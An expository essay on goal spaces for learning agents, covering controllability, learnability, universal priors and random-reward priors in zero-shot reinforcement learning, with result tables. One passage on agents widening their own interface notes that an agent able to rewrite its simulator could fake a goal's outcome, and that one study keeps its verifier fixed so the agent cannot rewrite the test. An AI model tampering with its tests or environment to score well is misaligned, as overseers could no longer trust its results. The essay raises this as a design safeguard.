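A satisfiable goal has some record that would earn 1, but the agent may be unable to produce that record. If the heater is in a locked cupboard, the robot can measure the temperature perfectly but cannot affect it. On a sunny morning the room may have a 70% chance of getting warmer whatever the robot does. The score varies from day to day, but every policy has an expected score of 0.7, so the robot has no reason to prefer one to another. One way to measure the agent's control over a goal is to subtract the lowest expected score its policies can achieve from the highest. Here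 the difference is zero. It is also zero in OMNI-EPIC for a goal about heat if the simulator does not model heat.

*OSWorld-Pro* (2026), an evaluation of agents that operate computers, labels each subgoal that the agent is working towards according to whether success is possible if the agent keeps taking appropriate actions. For example, a bug, a missing file or the limits of the sandbox (the closed environment in which the agent runs) can make success impossible. The label distinguishes an agent that acted badly from one that had no way to succeed. It can also change during a task, as it would for our robot if someone locked the cupboard halfway through.

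An agent's own design can also put a goal out of reach. Xu and colleagues built on an earlier robot controller that observed only the robot's body. If two rewards differed only in where a box should go, that controller could behave identically under both, even though the reward programs could read the box's position. They added information about objects and trained the controller to use it. When copying recorded movements with a box, the old controller succeeded in 8% of cases and the new one in 60%. A version of the new controller without information about the object's position and motion succeeded in 20%, although the scoring still had access to everything. This version also had less training, so the comparison is not exact.

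Their controller is also limited because it does not train afresh for each reward. It applies the reward to a fixed bank of about 50,000 states from its earlier training, and combines the high-scoring ones in a weighted average to form an instruction for a single policy. A state with reward r gets a weight proportional to r × exp(βr), so a higher β gives more influence to the best-scoring states. Kicking is rare in the training data, so for one set of tests Xu and colleagues filled the bank with extra examples of it. They used the same program, for moving a box using only the feet, with different values of β. With β at 0, the program never succeeded, because the relevant states had too little weight in the average. With β at 10, it succeeded in 59.4% of trials. With β at 30, the success rate fell to 28.1%, as nearly all the weight rested on three states.

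### Learning to do it

Even if the heater is within reach, the robot still has to discover how to use it. Yang and colleagues ask which goals an agent can reliably learn in an environment with finitely many states and actions but unknown workings. Their standard is called PAC, for "probably approximately correct". A goal meets it if some algorithm can, for any positive ε and δ, find a policy whose expected score is within ε of the best with probability at least 1 − δ. The number of samples the algorithm needs must have an upper bound that depends only on ε, δ and the numbers of states and actions, because the agent knows nothing else in advance.

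In an earlier paper, *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives* (2021), the same researchers prove that temporal-logic goals meet this standard if and only if they have a finite horizon. "Eventually, the room is warm" has an infinite horizon because it sets no deadline. For example, the robot might have to choose between two control rooms, knowing that the door will lock behind it. In one room, each press of the heater button works with a tiny probability p. In the other, the button is disconnected. If the robot chooses the room with the working button and keeps pressing, it is certain to succeed eventually, but if it chooses the other room, it never will.

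The robot can practise in both rooms, but after n presses the probability that it has seen the heater start is at most np. For any n that the designer allows, p could be so small that the robot almost certainly learns nothing and has to guess. A deadline solves this problem, but only by making the choice of room matter very little when p is small. If the robot has only 100 presses, even the correct room works with probability at most 100p, so a wrong guess barely reduces its chance of success.

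More encouragingly for universal goal spaces, the later paper shows that every computable objective is PAC-learnable. An objective here scores an infinite history, and it is computable if a program can approximate the score as closely as required. The program has to answer after reading a finite part of the history, so whatever comes later can make only a small difference. For example, if rewards lie between 0 and 1 and γ is 0.9, everything after the first 44 steps adds less than 0.1 to the total, so the agent can treat the problem as ending there.

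A goal program that scores episodes of a fixed length and always finishes meets this condition automatically. So in Yang and colleagues' setting, where the agent sees the state and can return to the start at any time, a universal language for such programs contains no unlearnable goals. But a learnable goal may still need an impractical number of samples, so in practice the limit is how much training the agent gets. If warming the room takes twelve correct actions in a row and the robot chooses each one at random from ten, it will succeed about once in a trillion attempts.

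A system that concentrates on goals where it is improving may hardly try a goal where it sees no improvement. *MAGELLAN* (Gaven, Carta and colleagues, 2025) studies a language-model agent that chooses which of its many goals to practise in a text-based world. The agent's competence at a goal is its probability of achieving it within a set number of steps. The agent favours goals for which its estimated competence has recently changed, and by the end of training it makes only 20% of its choices at random. If there were 10,000 goals, one with no estimated change would then come up about once in 50,000 choices.

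MAGELLAN reduces this problem by estimating the agent's competence at a goal from the goal's wording, so success at one goal also changes the estimates for similar ones. Gaven and colleagues report that, of the methods they compared, only MAGELLAN allowed the agent to master the whole of a large and changing goal space. It would presumably help less with a goal unlike any the agent has practised.

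The way a designer writes the reward can also decide whether the agent succeeds. Xu and colleagues judge each task with a fixed verifier that is separate from the reward program guiding the robot. For tipping a box onto a new face, a human-written reward and a language model's first attempt both had a success rate of 0%, even after an optimiser tuned their numerical settings. The rate rose to 95.3% after the language model revised its program over several rounds using reports of what had gone wrong, with the controller and verifier unchanged. Across eight kinds of task, the average rates were 18% for the tuned human reward, 34.6% for the tuned first attempt and 86.5% for the revised program.

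### Can an agent widen its own interface?

A capable agent might be able to extend the interface it starts with, so a missing variable may rule out a goal only temporarily. A robot that cannot sense temperature could build a thermometer, just as people built cameras to detect infrared light, which they cannot see. An agent in a simulator might rewrite the simulator to include heat.

This is a good reply to the claim that an interface permanently closes off goals, but it assumes that the agent can build the new interface using the old one. The robot needs suitable parts, enough skill to assemble them and some reason to try. It also needs a way to tell whether the thermometer works, and it has no other measure of temperature to compare the readings with. It could check that the thermometer gives a steady reading in melting ice and a higher one in boiling water, since a camera can recognise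 both. This works because temperature has visible effects. The robot couldn't calibrate an instrument for a fact that affects nothing it can already sense.

The reply also assumes that goal programs can read the new instrument. If the programs can read the camera's raw images, the robot can put the thermometer in front of the camera. If they can read only a declared list of names, someone has to add the temperature to the list. In *InterEvolve*, the researchers, not the agent, gave the controller its information about objects.

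An agent that can rewrite its simulator to add heat to a room can probably also set the room's temperature to 30 degrees without touching the heater, and the goal program would still give it the maximum score. Xu and colleagues keep their verifier fixed so that the agent cannot make a task easier by rewriting the test. A designer who lets an agent widen its interface must similarly choose which parts the agent may not change.

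A goal program may never return a verdict, and better sensors can't fix that. A faster computer allows longer time limits, but no instrument can determine whether an arbitrary goal program will finish.

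## Can goals be drawn from a universal space without any bias?

However many goals a language can express, the agent still has to pick one. Giving every goal the same probability would not remove the designer's influence over that choice, because the result depends on how the designer describes the world. Equal probabilities are also impossible if there are infinitely many goals. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) describes a similar rule for beliefs, the principle of indifference, which gives every explanation equal probability when there is no reason to prefer one.

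### A world with 20 states

Suppose a world has 20 states, and a goal is any set of states that count as success. Each state is either in the set or out of it, so there are 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 goals. A computer can draw one with equal probability for every goal by tossing a fair coin for each state to decide whether it is in the set.

Few people would choose the goals that this draw produces. Only 20 goals have the form "reach this one state", so the draw produces one of them about 0.002% of the time. The typical goal accepts about half of the 20 states. About 74% of goals accept between 8 and 12 states, and only 0.13% accept three or fewer. An agent that ignores its goal therefore has about an even chance of satisfying it at any moment.

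Most of these goals also have no pattern. Knowing which of the first 19 states a goal accepts does not help predict whether it accepts the twentieth. Only 1,023 strings have fewer than 10 bits, so in any given code fewer than 0.1% of the goals have a description that short. *Free Lunch for Optimisation under the Universal Distribution* (Everitt, Lattimore and Hutter, 2016) makes the same point about functions in general, that a uniform distribution puts most of its weight on functions that are random or nearly so.

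The odds also depend on what counts as a state. Suppose the designer splits one of the 20 states, "in the study", into "in the study with the lamp on" and "in the study with the lamp off". There are now 21 states and 2,097,152 goals. Half of these goals depend on the lamp, which no goal could do before the split, because they accept exactly one of the two study states. The probability of the goal "be in the study, and nowhere else" has halved.

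If a finer description distinguishes ten brightness levels for the lamp, the study becomes ten states. A goal that ignores the brightness must accept all ten or none of them, which is 2 of the 1,024 possible combinations. About 99.8% of goals now depend on the lamp's brightness, although the world is the same and nobody decided that the lamp was important.

Even if everyone agrees on the 20 states, there is more than one way to give goals equal chances. The designer could first draw the number of accepted states, with every number from 0 to 20 equally likely, and then draw a set of that size. "Reach this one state" goals would then come up 4.8% of the time, about 2,500 times as often as when every set is equally likely. No method can make all sets equally likely and also make all sizes equally likely.

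### An infinite list

The programs in a universal language express infinitely many different goals. Each program is a finite text, so we can arrange the goals in an infinite numbered list. No uniform distribution exists over such a list.

The proof relies on countable additivity, the standard rule that the probability of getting one of a list of separate outcomes is the sum of their probabilities, even if the list is infinite. Suppose every goal has the same probability p. If p is zero, the sum is zero, but it should be 1 because the draw has to produce some goal. If p is positive, the sum exceeds 1 after finitely many goals. For example, if p is one in a billion, the first two billion goals have a total probability of 2.

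Every goal prior must therefore strongly favour some goals over others. The probabilities add up to 1, so their running total gets as close to 1 as we like after finitely many goals. For example, if goal number n has probability 1/(n(n + 1)), which gives 1/2, 1/6, 1/12 and so on, the first 999 goals share 99.9% of the probability and the infinitely many others share 0.1%. A flatter distribution might need trillions of goals to reach 99.9%, but the number would still be finite.

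One way to get around the proof is to give up countable additivity and require only that probabilities add up for finitely many outcomes. A finitely additive measure can give each goal probability 0 and the whole list probability 1. For instance, it can measure a set of goals by its share of the first n goals as n grows, which gives the even-numbered goals probability 1/2.

Such a measure provides no way to draw a goal. Suppose a computer tosses coins until it settles on one. If it can settle on goal g, it can do so after some finite number of tosses k, and that sequence of tosses has probability 2⁻ᵏ. So every goal it can draw has a probability above zero, whereas the measure assigns zero to every goal. The measure also depends on the order of the list. If we rearrange it so that two odd-numbered goals come before each even-numbered one, the share of even-numbered goals falls from a half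 to a third.

A designer could limit programs to, say, 1,000 bits and draw uniformly from those. If every string of bits counts as a program, about half of them have exactly 1,000 bits, and 99.9% have more than 990. The draw therefore almost always produces a program close to the maximum length, and raising the limit to 2,000 bits makes the typical program twice as long.

### Weighting programs by length

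The best-known alternative is the universal prior, which Ray Solomonoff proposed in 1964 for predicting data. It can also serve as a goal prior. Suppose the language marks where each program ends, so that no complete program is the beginning of a longer one. A computer tosses a fair coin for each bit and stops when the bits form a complete program. A particular program of 4 bits then has a probability of 2⁻⁴, or one in 16, and a program of ℓ bits has a probability of 2^(−ℓ). The probability of a goal g in a language U is the sum over all the programs that express it:

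P_U(g) = Σ 2^(−ℓ(p)), for every program p that expresses g in U

If the description length K_U(g) is the length of the shortest such program, the goal's probability is at least 2^(−K_U(g)).

Drawing a goal this way is easy, but in general nobody can calculate its probability. That would require knowing which programs express the same goal, and Rice's theorem rules out a general test for this. The draw can also produce a program that never returns a score, so the system still needs a selection rule to handle such programs.

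Program length depends on the language, and the invariance theorem limits by how much. Suppose U and V are both universal. We can then write an interpreter in U, which is a program that reads V's programs and runs them. If the interpreter has c bits, placing it in front of any V program gives a U program for the same goal, so:

K_U(g) ≤ K_V(g) + c

An interpreter in the other direction gives the same kind of limit. A goal's description lengths in the two languages therefore differ by at most a constant, which depends on the languages but not on the goal.

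According to *Realism about the external world* (2026), researchers in this field have largely treated the choice of universal machine as insignificant for this reason. That is reasonable for measuring the length of long programs, since a 1,000-bit interpreter adds only 0.1% to a million-bit program. It is much less reasonable for drawing goals, because each extra bit halves a goal's probability. A difference of 1,000 bits changes that probability by a factor of 2¹⁰⁰⁰, a 302-digit number.

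### The same goal in 4 bits or 24

A 20-bit difference in program length is enough to change what an agent does. Suppose a goal has a 4-bit program in one language, but its shortest program in another is 24 bits long. Counting only these programs, its probability is 1 in 16 in the first language and 1 in 16,777,216 in the second, a ratio of 2²⁰, or about a million. An agent that draws a new goal every minute would draw this one about every 16 minutes in the first language and about once in 32 years in the second. Both languages are universal, and the difference is consistent with the invariance theorem if the theorem's constant is at least 20 bits.

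Differences like this do not require a trick. *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (Neth, 2022) attributes them to which operations a language treats as basic, and refers to an example by the philosopher Nelson Goodman. In a version for goals, call a lamp "grue" if it shines green before noon and blue afterwards, and "bleen" if it shines blue before noon and green afterwards. In a language with short words for green and blue, "keep the lamp green" might take 4 bits, while "keep the lamp grue" has to mention noon and might take 24. In a language with short words for grue and bleen, the lengths are reversed, because keeping the lamp green means keeping it grue before noon and bleen afterwards. In each language, the 20-bit difference makes the goal with the shorter description about a million times as likely as the other.

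The theorem limits the difference only after we have chosen the two languages. If we start with a sequence of bits and then choose the languages, the difference between its two description lengths can be "literally anything", as Sterkenburg (2026) notes in *Solomonoff induction*.

*Stationary Algorithmic Probability* (Müller, 2010) shows how the choice of universal computer can change a string's probability. A string s of a million coin tosses almost certainly has no short program on an ordinary universal computer, so a random program prints it with probability of about 2^(−1,000,000). A second computer prints s if its input is 0. If its input starts with 1, it ignores the 1 and runs the rest as the ordinary computer would. This second computer is also universal, but on random input it prints s more than half the time. A designer could use the same method to give a favourite goal half of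 all draws. Every other goal would remain in the language, with programs only one bit longer.

When the prior is used for prediction, its defenders can reply that the choice of universal machine matters less as evidence accumulates, because, as Neth explains, predictors based on different machines eventually converge. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* accepts that the choice can still have a significant effect in the short term. Neth also argues that the reply fails for any predictor a computer could run, because computable approximations to these priors do not always converge.

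This reply does not work in the same way for goals. A prediction that the lamp will be green at one o'clock is wrong if the lamp is blue. But if the agent draws the goal of keeping the lamp green, a blue lamp only means that the agent still has to turn it green. The agent can learn from observations whether it has reached its goal, but not which goal it should have drawn.

### Müller's search for a natural machine

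Most people would say that Müller's second computer is rigged and the ordinary one is not. Müller tried to make this precise by measuring how many opening bits each computer must read to emulate the other, that is, to behave exactly like it from then on. The rigged computer can emulate the ordinary one after reading a single 1. The ordinary computer needs about a million bits to emulate the rigged one, because those bits have to include s. Perhaps unnatural computers are the ones that are hard to emulate.

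He turned this idea into a random walk. The walk starts at any universal computer, which reads a random bit. After that bit, the computer treats the rest of its input as some computer would, possibly a different one, and the walk moves to that computer. If only one of the two possible bits leads to a universal computer, the walk takes that bit. If the walk spent a fixed share of its time at each computer in the long run, wherever it started, hard-to-emulate computers should have small shares. Müller could then use the shares as weights to average over all universal computers, and the average would not depend on anyone's choice of machine.

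No such shares exist. Müller constructs an endless sequence of universal computers, M₁, M₂, M₃, …. Computer Mᵢ reads i bits and then behaves like the next computer in the sequence, unless all i bits are 0. The walk gets from Mᵢ to the next computer with probability 1 − 2⁻ⁱ, so the probability that it follows the sequence forever is ½ × ¾ × ⅞ × …, or about 0.29. Because the walk can leave and never come back, its long-run share at every computer is zero. Müller compares the sequence to a computer virus, since each member mostly produces slightly modified copies of itself.

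Some smaller collections of computers do have stable shares. In one of Müller's examples, a particular string of bits resets every computer in the collection to the same universal one. But someone has to choose the string and the computer, and different choices give different probabilities.

A deeper obstacle is what Müller calls renaming. If the same computable rule swaps outputs one for one on every computer in a collection, the computers emulate each other just as before, so the new collection has stable shares if the old one did. But the probabilities now belong to different outputs, and nothing about the emulations indicates which collection has the right names.

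Goals have the same ambiguity, because how short a goal is to write can depend on how the designer records the world. Suppose one designer records a robot's position as its distances east and north of a charger, and another records its distance and direction from the charger. "Stay on the east–west line through this point" is likely to be short for the first designer because it fixes only the distance north, while "Stay on this circle around the charger" is likely to be short for the second because it fixes only the distance from the charger. A computer can translate either record into the other, and neither is more fundamental.

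Renaming also explains why the walk fails on the full set of universal computers, which contains every renamed version of its members. If the walk had stable shares on this set, each output would have the same probability as infinitely many others. Each probability would then have to be zero, and the probabilities could not add up to one. A prior that is neutral between all names would have to be uniform over an infinite list, and no such prior exists.

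Müller's proofs cover his own method, but he argues that any other attempt will run into the same ambiguity. In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Leike and Hutter (2015) saw no prospect of a solution and constructed universal priors that make an idealised agent misbehave drastically.

### Can physics choose the machine?

In *Ultimate Intelligence Part I*, Özkural (2015) disagrees and proposes the universe itself as the reference machine. He measures the complexity of a message by the volume of the smallest physical machine that can emit it. A machine of volume V has a weight proportional to e^(−λV), where λ is a positive constant, so larger machines count for less. He gets the probability of a message by adding the weights of all the machines that emit it.

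Özkural uses this to answer the problem of rigged computers. A computer with a million arbitrary bits built in needs physical space to store them. The logician Panu Raatikainen had argued that no way of representing the computable functions is privileged over another, however bizarre the other looks. Özkural replies that rearranging the functions arbitrarily takes physical resources, so it is not a free choice.

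The proposal gives a reason to prefer some machines but does not single out one prior. Özkural suggests setting λ to 1 but adds that a smaller value may be better for physical reasons. If one goal's smallest machine is ten units larger than another's, its weight is about 22,000 times smaller when λ is 1, but only 2.7 times smaller when λ is 0.1. He also offers six other measures, based on energy and on action (energy multiplied by time), without choosing among them.

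Renaming remains a problem too. Özkural imagines a machine that emits photons, with each frequency standing for a symbol. If the messages are goals, someone has to decide which sequence of symbols stands for which goal, and a different choice would change which goal has the smallest machine.

The reason for using physical size is also less clear for goals than for prediction. Physical processes produce the data a predictor sees, so a physical measure of complexity might help it predict. But this doesn't explain why an agent should want something more often because a smaller machine can specify it. Özkural himself thinks difficult problems require prior knowledge, which he would add through a separate memory bank. For goals, the designer would also have to choose what that memory contains.

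### Why the universal prior may still be better than a uniform one

Everitt and colleagues accept that the universal prior depends on the reference machine, but argue that it is still better motivated than a uniform distribution. They consider an algorithm that searches for the highest value of an unknown function by trying points from a finite set one at a time. According to the "no free lunch" theorems, if every function is equally likely, all algorithms that never repeat a point perform equally well on average. An algorithm that moves toward higher values finds the maximum no sooner, on average, than one that moves toward lower values, because the values already seen give no information about the rest.

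They give several reasons to use the universal prior instead. If a computer program generated the function, it is natural to treat programs even-handedly, for example by tossing a fair coin for each bit. The universal prior also gives more weight to functions with some structure, and it fits the common preference for simple explanations. Finally, it has a property called dominance, which uniform distributions lack. For any computable distribution q, there is a positive constant c such that the universal prior gives every function at least c times the probability that q does.

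For goals, dominance means the universal prior always gives some weight to those that another designer's computable prior would favour, although c may be tiny. The universal prior also works better than the uniform draw in the lamp example. A program for "be in the study" doesn't need to mention brightness, so it can stay the same when the designer adds ten brightness levels to the interface. Its weight also stays roughly the same, whereas the uniform draw made goals that ignore brightness rare.

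On a rigged machine, the universal prior can give more than half its weight to a single arbitrary function. Everitt and colleagues therefore go too far when they say that the prior does not favour any particular class of functions.

Everitt and colleagues are more cautious about how much the universal prior helps. Simple functions can be hard to search. An example is a function that is 1 at a single point, the "needle", and 0 everywhere else. With a million points, specifying the needle's position takes only about 20 bits, compared with about a million bits for a typical function that takes the values 0 and 1. But if the needle is equally likely to be anywhere, any algorithm needs about 500,000 tries on average to find it. Everitt and colleagues prove that, under the universal prior, the expected number of tries still grows in proportion to the number of points, although the constant of proportionality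 may be extremely small. The goal "reach this one state" is a needle of this kind, so making short goals likely does not make the agent's goals easy to achieve.

### No neutral prior, but better and worse ones

Sterkenburg's results seem to support the view that one goal prior is as arbitrary as another. He shows that choosing a universal machine is equivalent to choosing the weights in a weighted average of hypotheses, so the machine gives no independent reason for the weights. Universality is supposed to justify universal priors, but all of them have it. He says arguments that one machine is the most natural "look suspiciously like arguments for particular inductive biases".

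Calling a prior "simple" does not make it unbiased either. Sterkenburg points out that any probability distribution corresponds to some way of measuring description length. For example, a designer who wants a goal to come up about once in 1,000 draws can give it a 10-bit code. She can give shorter codes to the goals she prefers, and those goals then count as simpler in her language.

But the lack of a neutral prior does not show that all priors are equally arbitrary. We can still criticise a prior that changes drastically when someone notices a lamp, or one with a million-bit exception hidden in its reference machine. Ordinary Python is not neutral, since it has short names for some operations and not for others. But a designer who adds a one-bit command for her favourite goal introduces a further preference, which we can ask her to justify.

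Large differences in goal length can also persist across reasonable languages. Suppose a world has a million states, and two languages can each interpret the other with 10,000 bits. A typical "reach this one state" goal needs about 20 bits to identify the state, plus whatever the language needs to express reaching it. A typical arbitrary set of states needs about a million bits. Switching languages changes each length by at most 10,000 bits, so if the single-state goal is far shorter than the arbitrary set in one language, it is far shorter in the other. The rigged computer is an exception only because an ordinary language needs about a million bits to interpret it.

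A stricter approach is to rely only on results that hold for every universal machine. *Realism about the external world* adopts this rule for its own theory's predictions. If we applied the rule to goals, we could conclude that every goal in the language has a probability above zero, but not which of two particular goals is more likely, because each is more likely than the other under some universal language. To compare them, we have to exclude some languages for reasons that the rule does not provide.

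Sterkenburg advises people who build learning systems to think hard about which bias their system has or should have, since it will inevitably have one. The same applies to goal priors. The designer of a robot meant to explore a house has a good reason to use a language with short names for rooms and furniture, but that language would be a poor choice for an agent meant to look for mathematical proofs. This language and one better suited to proofs could both be universal, so the designer's reason to prefer one comes from what the agent is meant to do.

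## What do agents learn from random reward functions?

No goal prior is neutral, but a designer can still choose a broad one and see what an agent learns from it. Researchers in zero-shot reinforcement learning do roughly this. They train an agent on recorded behaviour that has no reward labels, then give it a reward function to pursue without further training. *A Unified Framework for Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes this as transfer in which only the reward changes.

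The test reward is unknown during training, so many of these methods train agents on randomly drawn rewards. In the experiments below, rewards depend only on the current state, so the range of goals is much narrower than the space of all goal programs, but it is still wide enough to show how much the prior over rewards matters.

### Functional reward encoding

Frans, Park and colleagues (2024), in *Unsupervised Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning via Functional Reward Encodings*, train a single policy to pursue many different rewards. They start with a set of recorded movements, such as those of a simulated ant-like robot walking around a maze. Training then has four steps:

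1. Draw a reward function from the prior, pick 32 states from the recordings, and calculate the reward at each.
2. Feed the 32 pairs of states and rewards to a neural network called the encoder, which compresses them into a short list of numbers, z.
3. Give z to a second network, the decoder, which has to predict the rewards at eight other states. Training improves these predictions but penalises z for carrying more information than it needs, so z has to capture the pattern behind the 32 examples.
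4. When the encoder has stopped improving, freeze it. Then draw more reward functions, encode each one, and train a policy that takes z as an input to collect the corresponding rewards.

At test time, a user supplies 32 states with their rewards. If the rewards are higher further north, the encoder should produce a z similar to those it produced for northward rewards in training, and the policy should walk north.

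The prior draws equally from three families of reward functions. A goal-reaching reward is −1 on every step until the robot reaches a particular state. A linear reward multiplies each number describing the state by a random weight and adds the results. The third family is small neural networks with random weights, which give more irregular patterns of reward.

The second and third steps would fail if every state's reward were independent of the others, because the 32 examples would then give the decoder no information about the reward of any other state. Frans and colleagues therefore say that completely random functions lead to "incompressible representations". Such functions closely resemble the patternless goals that make up most of a uniform draw over sets of states.

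They also describe their prior as "hand-specified" and "somewhat ad hoc", and say it is unclear whether an optimal general choice exists. Under this prior, each weight in a linear reward has a 90% chance of being set to zero, so if 20 numbers describe a state, usually only about two affect the reward. In the maze, they left the robot's position out of the linear rewards because its large scale made training unstable. For two other simulated robots, they gave the encoder extra measurements, such as speed, because the test rewards depended on them.

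### What each family of rewards contributes

The table below compares functional reward encoding with two older methods, successor features and forward-backward representations. Scores run from 0 to 100, and the figure after each ± is the standard deviation across five training runs.

| Test | Functional reward encoding | Forward-backward | Successor features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant in a maze | 52.8 ± 18.2 | 25.8 ± 19.8 | 11.8 ± 12.6 |
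| Walking and running robots | 51.5 ± 6.3 | 43.4 ± 9.1 | 40.9 ± 1.9 |
| Robot in a kitchen | 66 ± 3 | 3 ± 6 | 1 ± 1 |
| Overall | 57 ± 9 | 24 ± 12 | 18 ± 5 |

Functional reward encoding scores higher overall, but these figures don't show that its prior is better, because the older methods also used a different learning algorithm and identified the test reward by linear regression, from 5,120 examples rather than 32. The older methods did better on some tasks. When the walking and running robots had to move at a given velocity, forward-backward representations scored 64 and 51, against 34 and 20 for functional reward encoding. *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that, in earlier experiments, forward-backward policies performed about 80% as well as leading methods trained on the test task.

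In a second experiment, which is more informative about the prior, Frans and colleagues trained maze agents on each possible subset of the three families, keeping the method and training budget the same.

| Training rewards | Reach a place | Move in a direction | Follow a noise pattern | Follow a path | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goals | 66.0 | 6.6 | 23.5 | 8.3 | 26.1 ± 8 |
| Linear | 6.0 | 55.5 | 14.4 | 50.5 | 31.6 ± 5 |
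| Networks | 24.0 | −6.6 | 18.5 | 65.4 | 25.3 ± 8 |
| Linear and networks | 8.0 | 47.9 | 14.8 | 58.5 | 32.3 ± 5 |
| Goals and networks | 52.0 | 5.1 | 19.7 | 58.6 | 33.8 ± 15 |
| Goals and linear | 54.0 | 67.1 | 10.7 | 55.8 | 46.9 ± 7 |
| All three | 48.8 | 55.2 | 21.3 | 63.8 | 47.3 ± 7 |

Agents mostly learned the kinds of task they had trained on. Those trained only on goals scored best at reaching places and among the worst at moving in a direction, while those trained only on linear rewards showed the reverse pattern.

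Frans and colleagues conclude that performance improves smoothly as the rewards become more diverse, but adding the networks to the other two families raised the average by only 0.4 points, much less than the variation between runs. The agent got better at following noise patterns and paths but worse at the other two tasks, for which it now had less practice.

The networks are the most flexible of the three families. A large enough network can approximate any continuous function, and even a small one can approximate a linear reward. The networks-only prior could therefore produce rewards close to those for moving in a direction, but the agent trained on it scored −6.6 on those tasks. It seems that a prior can include a kind of goal but produce it too rarely for the agent to learn it.

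A designer who knows more about the test tasks can add matching reward functions to the prior, such as random functions of the robot's position or velocity alone. Frans and colleagues do this without changing the network or the learning algorithm, so the designer's knowledge enters only through the prior.

### Which priors allow direct training?

Ollivier (2025), in *Tackling the Zero-Shot RL Loss Directly*, says it is unclear how much performance depends on using random networks as the prior. He starts from the way researchers judge these agents, which is by their average score on a set of test rewards. If we choose a prior to stand in for the unknown test rewards, the natural aim is to maximise the average score under that prior. Most methods train for something else. Ollivier proves that an algorithm can pursue this aim directly for three kinds of prior, and for mixtures of them:

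- White noise gives every state an independent random reward.
- A temporally smooth prior also gives random rewards, but makes them similar for states that tend to follow one another in the recordings.
- A scattered sparse prior picks a few states at random and gives them random positive or negative rewards, with zero everywhere else. With one state it is a goal-reaching prior, and with suitable weights it approaches white noise as the number of states grows.

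White noise can be on this list, even though Frans and colleagues say that completely random rewards cannot be compressed, because the agent doesn't need to reconstruct the whole reward function. Suppose a robot has to choose between two one-way loops of 100 states each, and can never leave the loop it picks. No short code can describe all 200 independent rewards. But if the robot is maximizing its long-run average reward, it only needs to know which loop has the higher average, which a single number can encode.

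The encoding generally has to map many rewards to the same z. *Exploration and Online Transfer with Behavioral Foundation Models* (2026) points out that a fixed-length list of numbers holds less information than the space of reward functions, so some approximation is inevitable. Ollivier proves that the best policy for each z is the optimal policy for the average of all the rewards that share that z. In successor-feature methods, z describes a reward as a weighted sum of state features. When rewards are drawn from white noise, the average reward for a given z is exactly that weighted sum, so Ollivier concludes that these methods implicitly rely on a white-noise prior.

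White noise also avoids part of the problem with the lamp in the study. Ollivier gives the reward at a state s a normal distribution with mean zero and variance 1/ρ(s), where ρ(s) is the share of the recordings spent in s. If the study accounts for 10% of the recordings, the variance is 10. Suppose the designer splits it into "lamp on" and "lamp off", with 5% each. The two rewards each have a variance of 20, but their average still has a variance of 10. Splitting the state therefore doesn't change the distribution of the study's average reward, although the reward now also depends on the lamp. However, states that the recorded robot rarely visited tend to get larger rewards, positive or negative, so whoever decided how to collect the data also influenced the prior.

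### Why white noise can produce narrow features

White noise and temporally smooth priors are both Gaussian and dense (they give a reward to nearly every state). Ollivier finds that such priors can lead an agent to ignore most of the world.

Suppose an agent can go straight to any of 100 states and stay there. The states' rewards are independent, with mean zero and variance 1, and the encoding can hold only one number. The agent could compare the total reward of the first 50 states with that of the other 50, and go to any state in the better half. Its expected reward is then only about 0.08, because a high total is only weak evidence that any single state has a high reward. If the agent instead compares just two states and goes to the better one, its expected reward is about 0.56, so the best encoding leaves out the other 98 states.

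Training tends to produce this kind of encoding. The policy heads for the states where the feature is most extreme, and learning then makes the feature more extreme at the states the policy visits. Ollivier calls this a "rich-get-richer" dynamic. He shows that, for a single feature, the same thing happens under any Gaussian prior, including the temporally smooth one, provided that the agent can reach and stay in any state and the discount γ is close to 1.

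The narrow feature is right for the chosen prior, so if it seems undesirable, the prior probably doesn't match the tasks we care about. The feature would be useless for most goal-reaching rewards, because the encoding contains no information about the goal's location when the goal is one of the other 98 states. A goal-reaching prior requires features that can distinguish every state.

Ollivier therefore suggests mixing dense and sparse priors, although he says it is unclear how far this would solve the problem. The maze experiment gives this some support. Goal-reaching rewards are sparse and linear ones are dense, and training on both gave an average score of 46.9, compared with 26.1 and 31.6 for training on either alone. But the experiment used functional reward encoding, which is a different method, so it tests the idea only indirectly.

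### Changing only the prior

*Improving Zero-Shot Offline RL via Behavioral Task Sampling* (Bendib, Perrin-Gilbert and Sigaud, 2026) compares priors more directly. It uses methods in which the reward for a state is a weighted sum of the state's features. The usual prior draws the weight vector uniformly from all directions.

If each state has 50 features, there are 50 dimensions in which the weights can vary. But the robot's body and the laws of physics may allow its behaviour to vary in only a few of them. Most random directions then have little to do with anything the robot can change, so all its policies receive similar scores. Bendib and colleagues prove that the average variance of scores between policies is:

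(λ₁ + λ₂ + … + λ_d) / d

Here d is the number of features, and the λs measure how much the robot's possible behaviours vary in each independent direction. If the λs add up to 5, the variance is 0.1 with 50 features but 0.005 with 1,000. With enough features, the differences between good and bad policies become too small to distinguish from training noise. Bendib and colleagues call this "signal dilution".

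Their alternative takes its goals from the recordings. They cut out random stretches of behaviour, add up the features along each stretch, counting later ones less, and use the total as a direction for the weights. They then fit a smooth distribution to these directions and draw training rewards from it. A recorded run, for instance, produces a reward that favours states like those in it.

Bendib and colleagues tested both priors with several ways of learning features, on simulated robots that had to walk, run, jump or flip. They kept the networks and training settings fixed. The new prior, which draws goals from recorded behaviour, gave better results in 13 of 15 comparisons and similar results in the other two, with an average improvement of 20%. As the number of features increased towards 1,000, performance under the uniform prior collapsed on two of the three robots, while performance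 under the new prior remained fairly stable. Mixing in some uniformly drawn rewards generally made results worse.

The new prior is a fitted mixture of Gaussian distributions, which generally gives every direction some probability density, so it need not exclude any direction. The improvement therefore seems to come from changing how likely each goal was, rather than which goals were possible.

But this improvement was measured on tasks that people chose, such as walking and running. Bendib and colleagues say that behaviours that are possible but rare in the recordings may be underrepresented, so an agent trained this way could be worse at unusual things its body can do. They also tested only locomotion, so the gain may not appear when a robot handles objects.

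Even an agent trained with a good prior can pursue the wrong goal, because it must still work out which reward it has been given. *Task Inference Beyond Least Squares in Behavioral Foundation Models* (2026) examines the usual method, which chooses the weights that best reproduce the reward on average. If most states have low rewards, the method can fit those states at the expense of the few with high rewards, and even assign high values to states that should have low ones. An alternative that also separates high-reward states from low-reward ones outperformed existing methods.

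### What most reward functions have in common

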